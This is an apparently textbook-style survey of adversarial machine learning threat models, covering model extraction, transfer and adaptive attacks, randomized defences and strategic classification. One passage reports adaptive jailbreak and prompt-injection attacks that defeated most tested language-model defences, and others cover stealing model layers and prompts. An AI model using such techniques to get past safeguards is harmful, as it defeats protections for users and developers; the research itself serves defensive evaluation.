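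NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same three categories in its taxonomy of attacks. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including any defences, while a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to send queries. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know a network's architecture but not its parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says that the main reason for studying white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case, without claiming that most attackers know this much.

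Papers use the labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found one paper that called an attacker "white-box" and another that called a very similar attacker "gray-box". Both attackers knew nearly everything about the model except its training data. Some "black-box" attackers have no data resembling the learner's, while others have complete models trained for the same task.

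### Published designs and public models

There are four arguments for assuming a fully informed attacker, and each is partly true. Designs and models become public, attackers can approximate those that stay secret, a system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, and underestimating an attacker does more harm than overestimating it.

Researchers usually disclose their designs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) obtained the source code of all 13 defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, either from a public site or by asking. Companies have less reason to share, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that commercial systems are closed source. Even in research, only half of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 came with public code.

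A company gives attackers more access to a model when it puts the model on users' devices. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies as evidence that attackers can reverse-engineer such a model and recover its parameters. One of those studies concerned Google's filter for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Huang and Liang explain that Google has since added a neural network to the phishing detector in its Chrome browser. The detector reports millions of attacks a week, so a way past it would be valuable to many criminals.

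Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, which makes every user a potential white-box attacker. A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own product can hide only the changes it has made.

### Copying a model that stays hidden

An attacker can often find a good reply without recovering the model. *Adversarial Learning* (2005) studies what a spammer could find out by sending test messages. Its authors, Lowd and Meek, objected that earlier work unrealistically assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. Their spammer wants a message that gets through and is nearly as good for the spammer as any that would, using a number of tests at most polynomial in the number of features. For linear filters, which add up weighted features, Lowd and Meek give efficient algorithms and test them on spam data.

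Finding the lowest-cost attack is easier than copying the filter because, when costs add up across continuous features, that attack needs to change only one feature. Suppose the spammer must lower a message's score by 6. Changing one feature costs 1 per unit and lowers the score by 2 per unit, while changing another costs 3 per unit and lowers it by 3 per unit. Using the first costs 3 in total and using the second costs 6, so the spammer only needs to find the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost.

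*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to classifiers for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex set, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The attacker can again get close to the lowest cost in polynomially many queries, without working out the classifier's boundary. That can still be a large number of queries, and a spammer whose account closes after 50 messages may never get to send that many.

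Attackers can also train a copy on a deployed model's answers. *ModelShield* (2024) describes how researchers imitated text classifiers that returned probabilities, and then a translation system that returned only text. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) covers later work on copying a language model's abilities, recovering its training data and stealing its prompts.

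Attackers can sometimes recover the parameters themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted one complete layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the exact width of the corresponding layer in gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its contents would cost under $2,000 in queries. One layer is too small a part of a language model to let an attacker run a copy, but OpenAI had treated even the width as confidential.

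The easiest approach is a transfer attack, which needs no queries because an attack prepared on one model often works on another trained for the same task. Biggio and Roli trace the first demonstration to work that came before similar tests on deep networks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested transfer attacks by combining 24 public networks with 11 attack algorithms, for a total of 264 attacks for each image collection. The most successful one lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 80.4% to 0.0% on ImageNet. The attacker had not seen the network's parameters, but the figures assume that it knew which of the 264 attacks to choose.

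Robust networks are harder to attack in this way. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, did much better against attacks prepared on an independently trained copy than against white-box attacks. Hiding a model therefore gives a fragile model very little protection and a robust one somewhat more.

### What a white-box test proves

A fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can, because it can ignore what it knows. A worst-case bound derived for a fully informed attacker therefore holds whatever the attacker knows.

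The same reasoning fails for a learner who has only predicted how an informed attacker will reply. In the two-filter game, a provider using filter A loses 3 if a rational spammer sees the filter, but 10 if the spammer can't see it and expects filter B. Assuming full knowledge is cautious only if the analysis also allows the attacker to choose the most harmful reply.

A white-box test is also weaker than a proof. Let M be the largest loss that a fully informed attacker could cause, T the loss under the attack that the tester found, and B the loss that some black-box attacker causes in practice. Then

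$$T\le M\qquad\text{and}\qquad B\le M,$$

but B can still be larger than T. The tester may know every parameter and search badly, while the black-box attacker knows none of them and gets further by persistence or luck. Carlini and colleagues write that a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, which is right only if the evaluation comes close to M.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless, which stops attacks that follow gradients but does not remove the inputs that fool the model. Using better searches, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that the defences' designers had set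 for attacks. The accuracy of the six fell to between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on useless gradients, kept an accuracy of 47%.

An evaluator can check for several signs of a poor search. One is that a black-box attack beats the white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has all the same options. Another is that random guessing finds harmful changes that the white-box attack missed. A third is that the model still gets some images right when the attacker may change them without limit. Any of these results shows that the search was poor, but their absence doesn't prove that it was good.

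Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence being tested. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some such test, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 of the defences they studied and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. Many of the original evaluators had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. The 13 are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, but they did not drop any after seeing the results. They sent their findings to the designers, who accepted them in every case but one, where nobody replied.

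Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies this by describing a tool that builds an attack for each defence from known components. On 24 defences, the tool did clearly better than AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 10 and about as well or slightly better on the rest. Automation can therefore catch some weak evaluations, although the tool relies on techniques that people had already found.

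The same mistakes have returned with language models. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read for another user. The reported attack success rate had been near zero for most of the defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. Two defences that had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones.

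In an online contest with over 500 participants, people also succeeded in every scenario tested, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Nasr and colleagues report that methods using a language model's gradients are still unreliable, and that skilled people routinely do better than automated attacks. Against image classifiers, however, a simple program that followed gradients beat any human. White-box access to a language model is therefore a smaller advantage than it sounds, and an automated white-box test may find fewer weaknesses than a patient person who can only type prompts.

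Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can fail, not how much work that takes. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the sense that a cipher is if it can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware. This standard is reasonable when someone claims that a defence stops all attacks. But a company can't infer from a 90% attack success rate under these conditions how often an attacker who has only an evening will succeed.

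*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the current state of defences for images. Adversarial training still works under adaptive tests, but it scales poorly and protects badly against types of attack it was not trained on. Certificates prove robustness, but typically only to changes smaller than people can see. No defence yet is provable, robust in practice and reasonably efficient.

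### How real attackers behave

Practitioners often consider white-box tests irrelevant. At a seminar in 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues then searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of any attack that used gradients. They also studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

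In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on what they already knew about phishing. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries alone is misleading, since an attack that saves queries may take more of the attacker's time.

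Their account of Facebook's spam detector shows how little some attackers can see. The detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. The system combines several layers' results and does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which layer stopped a message, or even that a model was involved.

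Two papers on network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in computer traffic, make this argument. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites as evidence that no real attacker has been found who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see these detectors' parameters and that the detectors are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. On this view, the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly, and expensive defenses against gradient-based attacks are mostly wasted.

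There is good evidence that most attackers use simple methods, but the evidence on whether any use sophisticated ones is weaker. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed, understood and reported. The 9,000 phishing pages were those the detector classified with low confidence, so they would not include a well-made attack that it confidently classified as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

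Gradients are also only one way to use knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection by assuming that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search but choose candidate changes at random. The search would take longer but could reach the same result. The paper does not test this assumption on real attackers.

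Not every attacker has to be skilled, either. Biggio and Roli describe phishing kits that automatically break into vulnerable websites and hide phishing pages in them, which lets people with little expertise run large campaigns. One expert who studies a detector closely can build what they learn into such a kit. A defender who assumes attackers know only as much as the average criminal will then underestimate all of the kit's users.

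Simple attacks pose a different problem for white-box tests, which can assume far too much about what attackers know and still leave out what they do. Most of these tests permit only small numerical changes. The teams in the phishing contest beat the detector by changing web pages in ways that made sense to someone who knows phishing, and spammers did something similar in 2005 when they began to put their text inside pictures. The phishing teams knew almost nothing about the detector, so their success is no argument for keeping models secret.

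### Defending only against transferred attacks

If few attackers see the model, a learner may do better by preparing for those who don't. PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues' method, assumes that the attacker can download public networks and prepare attacks on them, but cannot train a network or send the target many queries. They think this assumption suits malware detection and authentication, where a failed attempt may get the attacker caught.

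Assuming that the attacker transfers attacks from a public network makes training easier. A transferred attack depends only on that network, so the learner can prepare it in advance, whereas adversarial training needs a new attack at every step. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the training data take about half as much computation this way as they do with adversarial training.

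The attacker in this game is limited to 264 ready-made attacks, but Sitawarin and colleagues still let it pick the one that does the most damage to the deployed network. PubDef is therefore a form of worst-case training with a much smaller set of attacks.

The PubDef paper first tested a game with four public networks and one attack algorithm. The learner trained four networks of its own, each against attacks from a single public network, and could choose among them at random. In equilibrium, its accuracy under attack was 73.0%. A single network trained against all four attacks at once scored between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the attack. PubDef therefore trains one network, using three or four public networks whose developers trained them in different ways.

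| Images | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strongest of the 264 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 80.4% | 0.0% |
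| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef's large gains don't come from memorising the attacks used in training. It trained on at most four of the 264 attacks. The strongest of all 264 lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points more than the strongest of those four on CIFAR-10, and by 7.6 points more on ImageNet. Attacks prepared on several public networks together were no more successful than the best attack from a single network.

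But a white-box attack reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, and query attacks are nearly as effective. On CIFAR-10, a standard query attack lowered its accuracy to 55.2% after 100 queries per image and 8.8% after 1,000, while the adversarially trained network still had 67.3% after 1,000. Adding random noise to the inputs made both networks more robust. With noise, PubDef had 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries and 88.9% on images that had not been attacked, compared with 78.9% and 85.0% for the adversarially trained network. The attack was not designed for this combination of defences, so an adaptive attacker might do better. Sitawarin and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute model, perhaps using the target's answers as labels.

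PubDef's results allow a rough test of the claim that underestimating an attacker does more harm than overestimating one. Suppose that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network would be 50% accurate under a white-box attack. On attacked images, a learner who prepares for transferred attacks but meets a white-box attacker then loses 50 points of accuracy, while one who makes the opposite mistake loses about 20. Counting only these images, PubDef is the better choice if fewer than about 28% of the attacks are white-box.

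The learner who overestimates the attacker also loses about 11 points of accuracy on unaltered images. If attackers alter fewer than about 18% of the images, PubDef makes fewer errors in total even when every attack is white-box. This calculation counts all errors equally, which is reasonable for sorting personal photographs. For a malware detector, one malicious file that gets through may do more harm than thousands of false alarms, and an attacker who has found such a file can send it again. Underestimating the attacker is then the worse mistake, but only because of the harm a successful attack does, so the learner has to estimate that harm before relying on the rule.

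### What a grey-box or black-box claim has to specify

Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues reject tests in which the attacker doesn't know that a defence exists, but they accept that testing a spam filter whose parameters the attacker can't reach is different from testing a self-driving car for its worst possible failure. They also require a threat model precise enough for an experiment to prove a defence's claims wrong, so describing a less informed attacker only as "black-box" is not enough.

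A robustness claim should first state which of these the attacker knows: the defence's design, the features, the training data, the architecture and the parameters. Kerckhoffs's principle requires assuming that the attacker knows the design, even if the parameters are secret.

It also needs a query budget, since PubDef without noise looks moderately robust at 100 queries and almost defenceless at 1,000. The budget should apply per attacker rather than per account, because someone with 50 accounts can make 5,000 queries under a limit of 100 per account, and several attackers who share their results can draw on even more.

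The feedback from each query matters as much as the number of queries. An evaluator should state whether the attacker sees scores, only a decision, or nothing, how long the response takes, and whether the attacker can tell which part of the system produced it. An email provider that silently discards spam reveals less than one that returns an error message, although a spammer can still open an account with the same provider and check whether the message arrives.

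An evaluation needs to set separate limits on the attacker's time, computing power and human effort, as the phishing contest showed. Among the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's working time. A claim that a defence holds for a day against one specialist with a single graphics processor is modest but testable.

The attacker's access to similar models and data is the easiest condition to overlook, because it can change after the test. Someone may later publish a model closer to the learner's, and the learner cannot prevent this. A claim about transferred attacks should therefore give the date of the test and name the public models used, and the evaluator should repeat the test when closer models appear.

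*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) comes close to this standard. It tests a system meant to prevent outsiders' text from authorising actions. The attacker is a different language model from the one under attack, with a budget of 10 in each of 30 scenarios, and its information ranges from white-box to black-box. The black-box attacker receives only an ordinary answer, with no sign of whether its attack worked. However, the test provides help with interpreting that answer, which a real attacker would have to build, so the measured success rate should, if anything, be too high.

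In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, none of the 12 attempts to authorise an action succeeded. On their own, 12 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence, so the security claim depends mainly on the accompanying proof. The budget of 10 is also much smaller than those used in the searches of Nasr and colleagues. But because the paper states the budget, readers can see that the test does not cover an attacker who tries 10,000 times.

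Finally, a claim that relies on hidden parameters should state the loss if they leak and the time needed to replace the model. If PubDef's parameters leaked, its accuracy under attack would fall to 0% until the learner trained and deployed another network, and attackers might already have a good substitute model for that one too.

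## Secret randomness and limits on computation

A company whose network leaks has to train a new one. But if it has several networks and picks one at random for each input, the only secret it needs is the result of the draw, which is very easy to replace. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this secret. The attacker knows every model and its probability, but not which one will process the next input.

Suppose a mail provider has two filters. The word filter catches misspelled spam but misses spam inside pictures, and the picture filter does the opposite. For each spam message that gets through, the provider loses 1 and the spammer gains 1.

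| Provider's loss | Misspelled spam | Spam in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 0 | 1 |
| Picture filter | 1 | 0 |

If the spammer knows that the provider always uses the same filter, all of the spam arrives. If the provider instead tosses a fair coin to choose the filter for each message, only half arrives whichever disguise the spammer picks, even if the spammer knows about the coin.

### The minimax theorem and the order of moves

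John von Neumann proved in 1928 that moving first is no disadvantage in a game like this. Let q be the learner's probabilities over its models, r the attacker's probabilities over its attacks, and L(q, r) the learner's average loss. Then

$$\min_q\max_r L(q,r)=\max_r\min_q L(q,r).$$

On the left side, the learner commits first and the attacker replies, and on the right side the order is reversed. Both sides equal 1/2 in the example.

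The theorem requires exactly opposed interests, finitely many models and attacks, and players who can randomise without revealing their draws. If neither player can randomise, the left side of the example is 1 and the right side is 0, so whoever moves first loses. The order also matters when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. In the two-filter game, visibly committing to filter A lowers the provider's loss from 5 to 3. This advantage would disappear if the spammer's gain equalled the provider's loss.

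Neural networks have infinitely many possible parameters and attacks. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same equality holds for them if the loss stays between zero and a fixed maximum and takes the higher value wherever it jumps. A network's error count meets these conditions if its scores are continuous and a tied score counts as an error. The attacker then has an optimal strategy, but the learner may only have strategies that get arbitrarily close to optimal.

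A learner that must deploy a single network of a given size has no such guarantee. Gao and colleagues point out that the simultaneous game then has no Nash equilibrium. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) replaces the infinite game with a finite one over a list of known defences and attacks, which can be solved quickly by linear programming. The resulting mixture of defences is optimal only against the attacks on the list.

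### Mixtures that make attacks unprofitable

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who incurs a small penalty λ for every input it changes. For two classes, it proves that no single classifier and single attack form an equilibrium under this penalty. The attacker moves examples across the classifier's boundary, the learner relabels the region where they land, and the attacker then has a reason to attack somewhere else.

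They also prove that a mixture can improve on any single classifier. The learner finds the best attack on that classifier, adds a second classifier that is the best reply to the attack, and uses the second with a probability below λ. An attack that fools only the second classifier then succeeds too rarely to outweigh its penalty, and many attacks on the first fail whenever the second is drawn. The score in this theorem is the error rate minus the attacker's penalties, so the theorem doesn't show that the mixture makes fewer errors when attacks carry no penalty.

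In their experiment, Pinot and colleagues used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on images altered to fool the first, the other 20%. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. On unaltered images, the mixture was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for the single network.

A weak attack may explain part of these gains. Suppose moving an image left fools one network and moving it right fools the other. The two gradients can cancel, so an attack that follows their average leaves the image unchanged, although a step either way would fool one of the networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls an attack inconsistent if it can miss a harmful change when every network classifies the original correctly, and warns that such attacks overstate robustness.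 Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that existing methods for building these mixtures had proved more vulnerable than their designers first claimed.

### When a single classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, consider an attacker who knows everything except the draw and can change inputs for free. For a mixture μ of classifiers h, they show that the error rate under attack is

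$$R(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}[R(h)]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi_\mu(x,y)].$$

The first term is the average error of the classifiers when each is used alone. The second is the "matching penny gap". For each example, it is the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single change can fool at once. For spam facing the word and picture filters, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If every classifier has the same weakness, the gap is zero and the mixture is no better than its members' average.

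A positive gap does not prove that the learner needs to randomise. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that, with two classes, some fixed threshold on the mixture's probabilities does at least as well as the mixture. For instance, the provider could block every message that either filter would block, which stops both disguises.

The disadvantage is that honest mail then has to pass both filters. Suppose half of the mail is disguised spam, half is honest, and each filter flags a different 10% of the honest mail. The coin toss gives an error rate of 30%. Blocking mail that either filter flags stops all the spam and blocks 20% of the honest mail, which lowers the error rate to 10%. If only 5% of the mail were spam, the provider would do better to block only mail that both filters flag. This would miss all the disguised spam but block no honest mail, for an error rate of 5%, compared with 12%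 for the coin toss.

The result also applies to an example that Meunier and colleagues use to argue for randomising. Half of the points are at 0 with label −1. The rest have label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, and another only to the right of 1/2. Under attack, each is wrong every time, while an even mixture of the two is wrong 75% of the time. But a classifier that always predicts −1 is wrong only 50% of the time. No classifier or mixture can do better, because the attacker can move every point to 0, where the two labels are equally common.

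The theorem shows only that some threshold works. Dbouk and Shanbhag give a case where averaging two classifiers' scores produces a fixed classifier that is less robust than either of them. Choosing between classifiers at random is never less robust than using the worst of them. It also requires running only one classifier per input, while a combined decision may require running all of them. For classifiers that add random noise to the input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness while keeping the performance.

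With three or more classes, randomising can be necessary to minimise errors under attack. For example, an attacker might be able to change any two of three photographs, of a cat, a dog and a fox, into the same blurred image, with a different image for each pair. A fixed classifier gives one answer to each blurred image, so it can't be correct for both photographs that share it. At most one photograph is therefore safe, and the classifier errs on at least two of the three under attack. If it chooses at random between the two possible answers, it errs only half the time. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct several distributions where randomising gives large gains and identify three structural conditions that the data must meet for any gain to be possible. Their examples are theoretical and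 don't show how often photographs meet these conditions.

### Random decisions about people

In strategic classification, a random rule can make it pointless for people to change their features. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with two kinds of applicant. It could describe a school that sees only whether a child's home has few books or many. Half of the children come from homes with many books and are qualified, while the other half come from homes with few books and are not. A family with few books can buy enough to have many for half of what a place is worth.

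Any fixed rule misjudges half of the children. If the school admits only children from homes with many books, all the other families buy books, and the school can't set a stricter threshold because there is no higher category. If it instead always admits children with many books and admits the others with probability 1/2, buying books raises a child's chance of admission by only 1/2. That gain is worth no more than the books cost, so families with few books don't buy more. The school then judges 75% of the children correctly.

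The school also has to keep its promise to use the random rule. Once nobody buys books, it can reject every child from a home with few books and be right every time. Families who expect this will buy books after all. Braverman and Garg prove, for the class of costs they study, that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the school gains by abandoning it after people have responded. They add that the law may require equal treatment of identical applicants. The rule also works less well when there are many schools, since an unqualified child who applies to ten such schools has a 99.9% chance of getting into at least one. Braverman and Garg suggest instead limiting the school to noisier information, which may be easier to enforce than a promise to ignore what it knows.

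Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the analysis to features of any dimension, with a new rule drawn for each person. They observe that the best random rule is never worse than the best fixed rule, because a random rule can put all its probability on the fixed one. They also claim that the best random rule is strictly better if the best fixed rule makes errors and two equally good fixed rules have no best response in common.

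This second claim is too strong. Suppose a lender has two possible tests, applicants can prepare for only one, and nobody passes unprepared. If 90% of applicants are qualified, announcing one test lets everyone in and misclassifies 10% of them. If the lender instead picks the test by a secret coin toss, everyone fails half the time and the error rises to 50%. The example meets both conditions, yet no other choice of probabilities gives a lower error than announcing one test. The proof assumes that any reply other than the best one lowers the learner's error. This is true of unqualified applicants but not of qualified ones, whose failures add errors just as wrong guesses about a hidden classifier do.

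### Repeated attempts

The even mixture of word and picture filters stops half of the spam on average, but some attackers need to succeed only once. If the provider draws a new filter for every attempt and failed attempts have no consequences, an attacker who tries ten times gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. If the provider draws once and keeps the result, the attacker needs at most two attempts, because a failure with one disguise reveals that the other will work. Every later message that uses the working disguise also gets through.

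Adding filters helps only if they have different weaknesses. This table gives the attacker's chance of at least one success, assuming that each disguise fools exactly one filter and that the provider draws every filter with equal probability.

| Filters | Attempts | New draw each time | Fixed draw, attacker varies the disguise | Fixed draw, attacker resends the same message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
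| 2 | 10 | 99.9% | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 100% | 1% |

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is about an attacker who resends the same input. If a classifier with fresh randomness is right with probability p on that input, it is right N times in a row with probability $p^N$, while a fixed classifier gives the same answer every time. They conclude that defences should avoid randomness where possible. Against an attacker who learns from failures and changes the input, however, a new draw does slightly better in the table.

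Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random numbers in three existing defences to test whether randomness made them robust. Two were about as robust as before. One of these, randomised smoothing, takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, and the fixed and random versions performed alike with about five or more copies. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and uses a separate model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when the noise was always the same, rose to 83% with two alternating noise patterns and fully recovered with three.

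Three patterns provide little secrecy, so the recovery probably shows that the attack worked poorly against changing noise, not that secrecy protected the images. An attack designed for all three patterns at once might do considerably better.

How strict a rate limit must be depends on the number of different weaknesses. To keep an attacker with 100 attempts across all accounts below a 5% chance of success, the provider in the table's example would need about 2,000 filters, whether or not it redraws the filter. Penalizing failures can work better than counting them. An attempt against the even mixture isn't worthwhile for an attacker who loses as much from a failure as it gains from a success.

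A defender who keeps a random draw fixed has to redraw before the attacker can learn the draw and exploit it. With two filters, that means redrawing after a single visible failure. Redrawing doesn't help if one attack works against most of the possible draws.

A keyed defence makes its random choices with a secret key. For example, the provider could feed the key and the message into a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and use that output to pick the filter. Resending the same message then never changes the filter, but adding a comma may change it, so the spammer can get a new draw with almost no effort. The provider could tie the choice to the sender's account instead, but a spammer could open more accounts. The filter's answers must also not reveal the key, and a replacement key must produce a model with different weaknesses without a long retraining.

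An evaluator should therefore build an attack that works well across many practice keys, test it on new keys, and report its success on a single attempt and over all permitted attempts.

### Attackers with limited computing power

An attacker who knows the exact model may still miss the best response because finding it takes too long. This is a form of limited rationality, but it differs from quantal response, in which the attacker knows its options but sometimes picks a worse one. An attacker with limited computation may still choose perfectly among the options it has found.

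Cryptographers call an attacker efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter n, such as the length of a key. A classifier is robust against efficient attackers if, for every such attacker A,

$$\Pr[A\text{ finds a permitted change that causes an error}]\le\varepsilon(n),$$

where ε(n) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The important words are "for every". A failed attack establishes the inequality for one attacker at most.

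*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) describes a defence that resizes each image at random and places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. It assumes that attackers know the range of sizes but not the draw. The defence's designers dismissed an attack over a large number of the 12,528 possible combinations as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence by searching for a change to the image that worked well on average over the random draws. An attacker can estimate that average from a sample of the combinations. The designers had seen the attacks they tried fail, but they had not proved that the search was hard.

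Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, prove a limit on all efficient attackers for a learning problem they construct. They start with an ordinary classifier that small changes to the input can fool, and attach a digital signature to every untampered example. A digital signature is a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce efficiently, but that anyone can check with a public key. If the signature is valid, the classifier answers as usual. Otherwise, it reports tampering.

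An attacker who changes the example now needs a valid signature for the altered version. An efficient attacker can't forge one, even with complete knowledge of the classifier, because the classifier contains only the public key. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one passes. The signature is short compared with the example, so replacing all of it still counts as a small change. The harmful inputs therefore exist inside the threat set, but no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of finding them.

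The proof assumes that efficient attackers can't forge signatures, which cryptographers rely on every day but have not proved. Garg and colleagues also show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers implies that some problems in NP are hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and it is easy to check whether a given change is small and fools the classifier. If every such problem were also easy to solve, an efficient attacker could find the change too.

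Ordinary trained models lack this protection because it comes from the signature rather than from anything the classifier has learned. Most honest inputs carry no signature proving they are unaltered. A camera could sign its photographs, but someone could still put a sticker on a stop sign before the camera takes the picture. A spammer writes the message and can sign it like any other sender. An attacker usually needs only a few gradient steps to fool an ordinary image classifier. To rely on the attacker's limited computing power, a defender would have to prove that finding changes that fool the deployed model is as hard as breaking a cipher or forging a signature.
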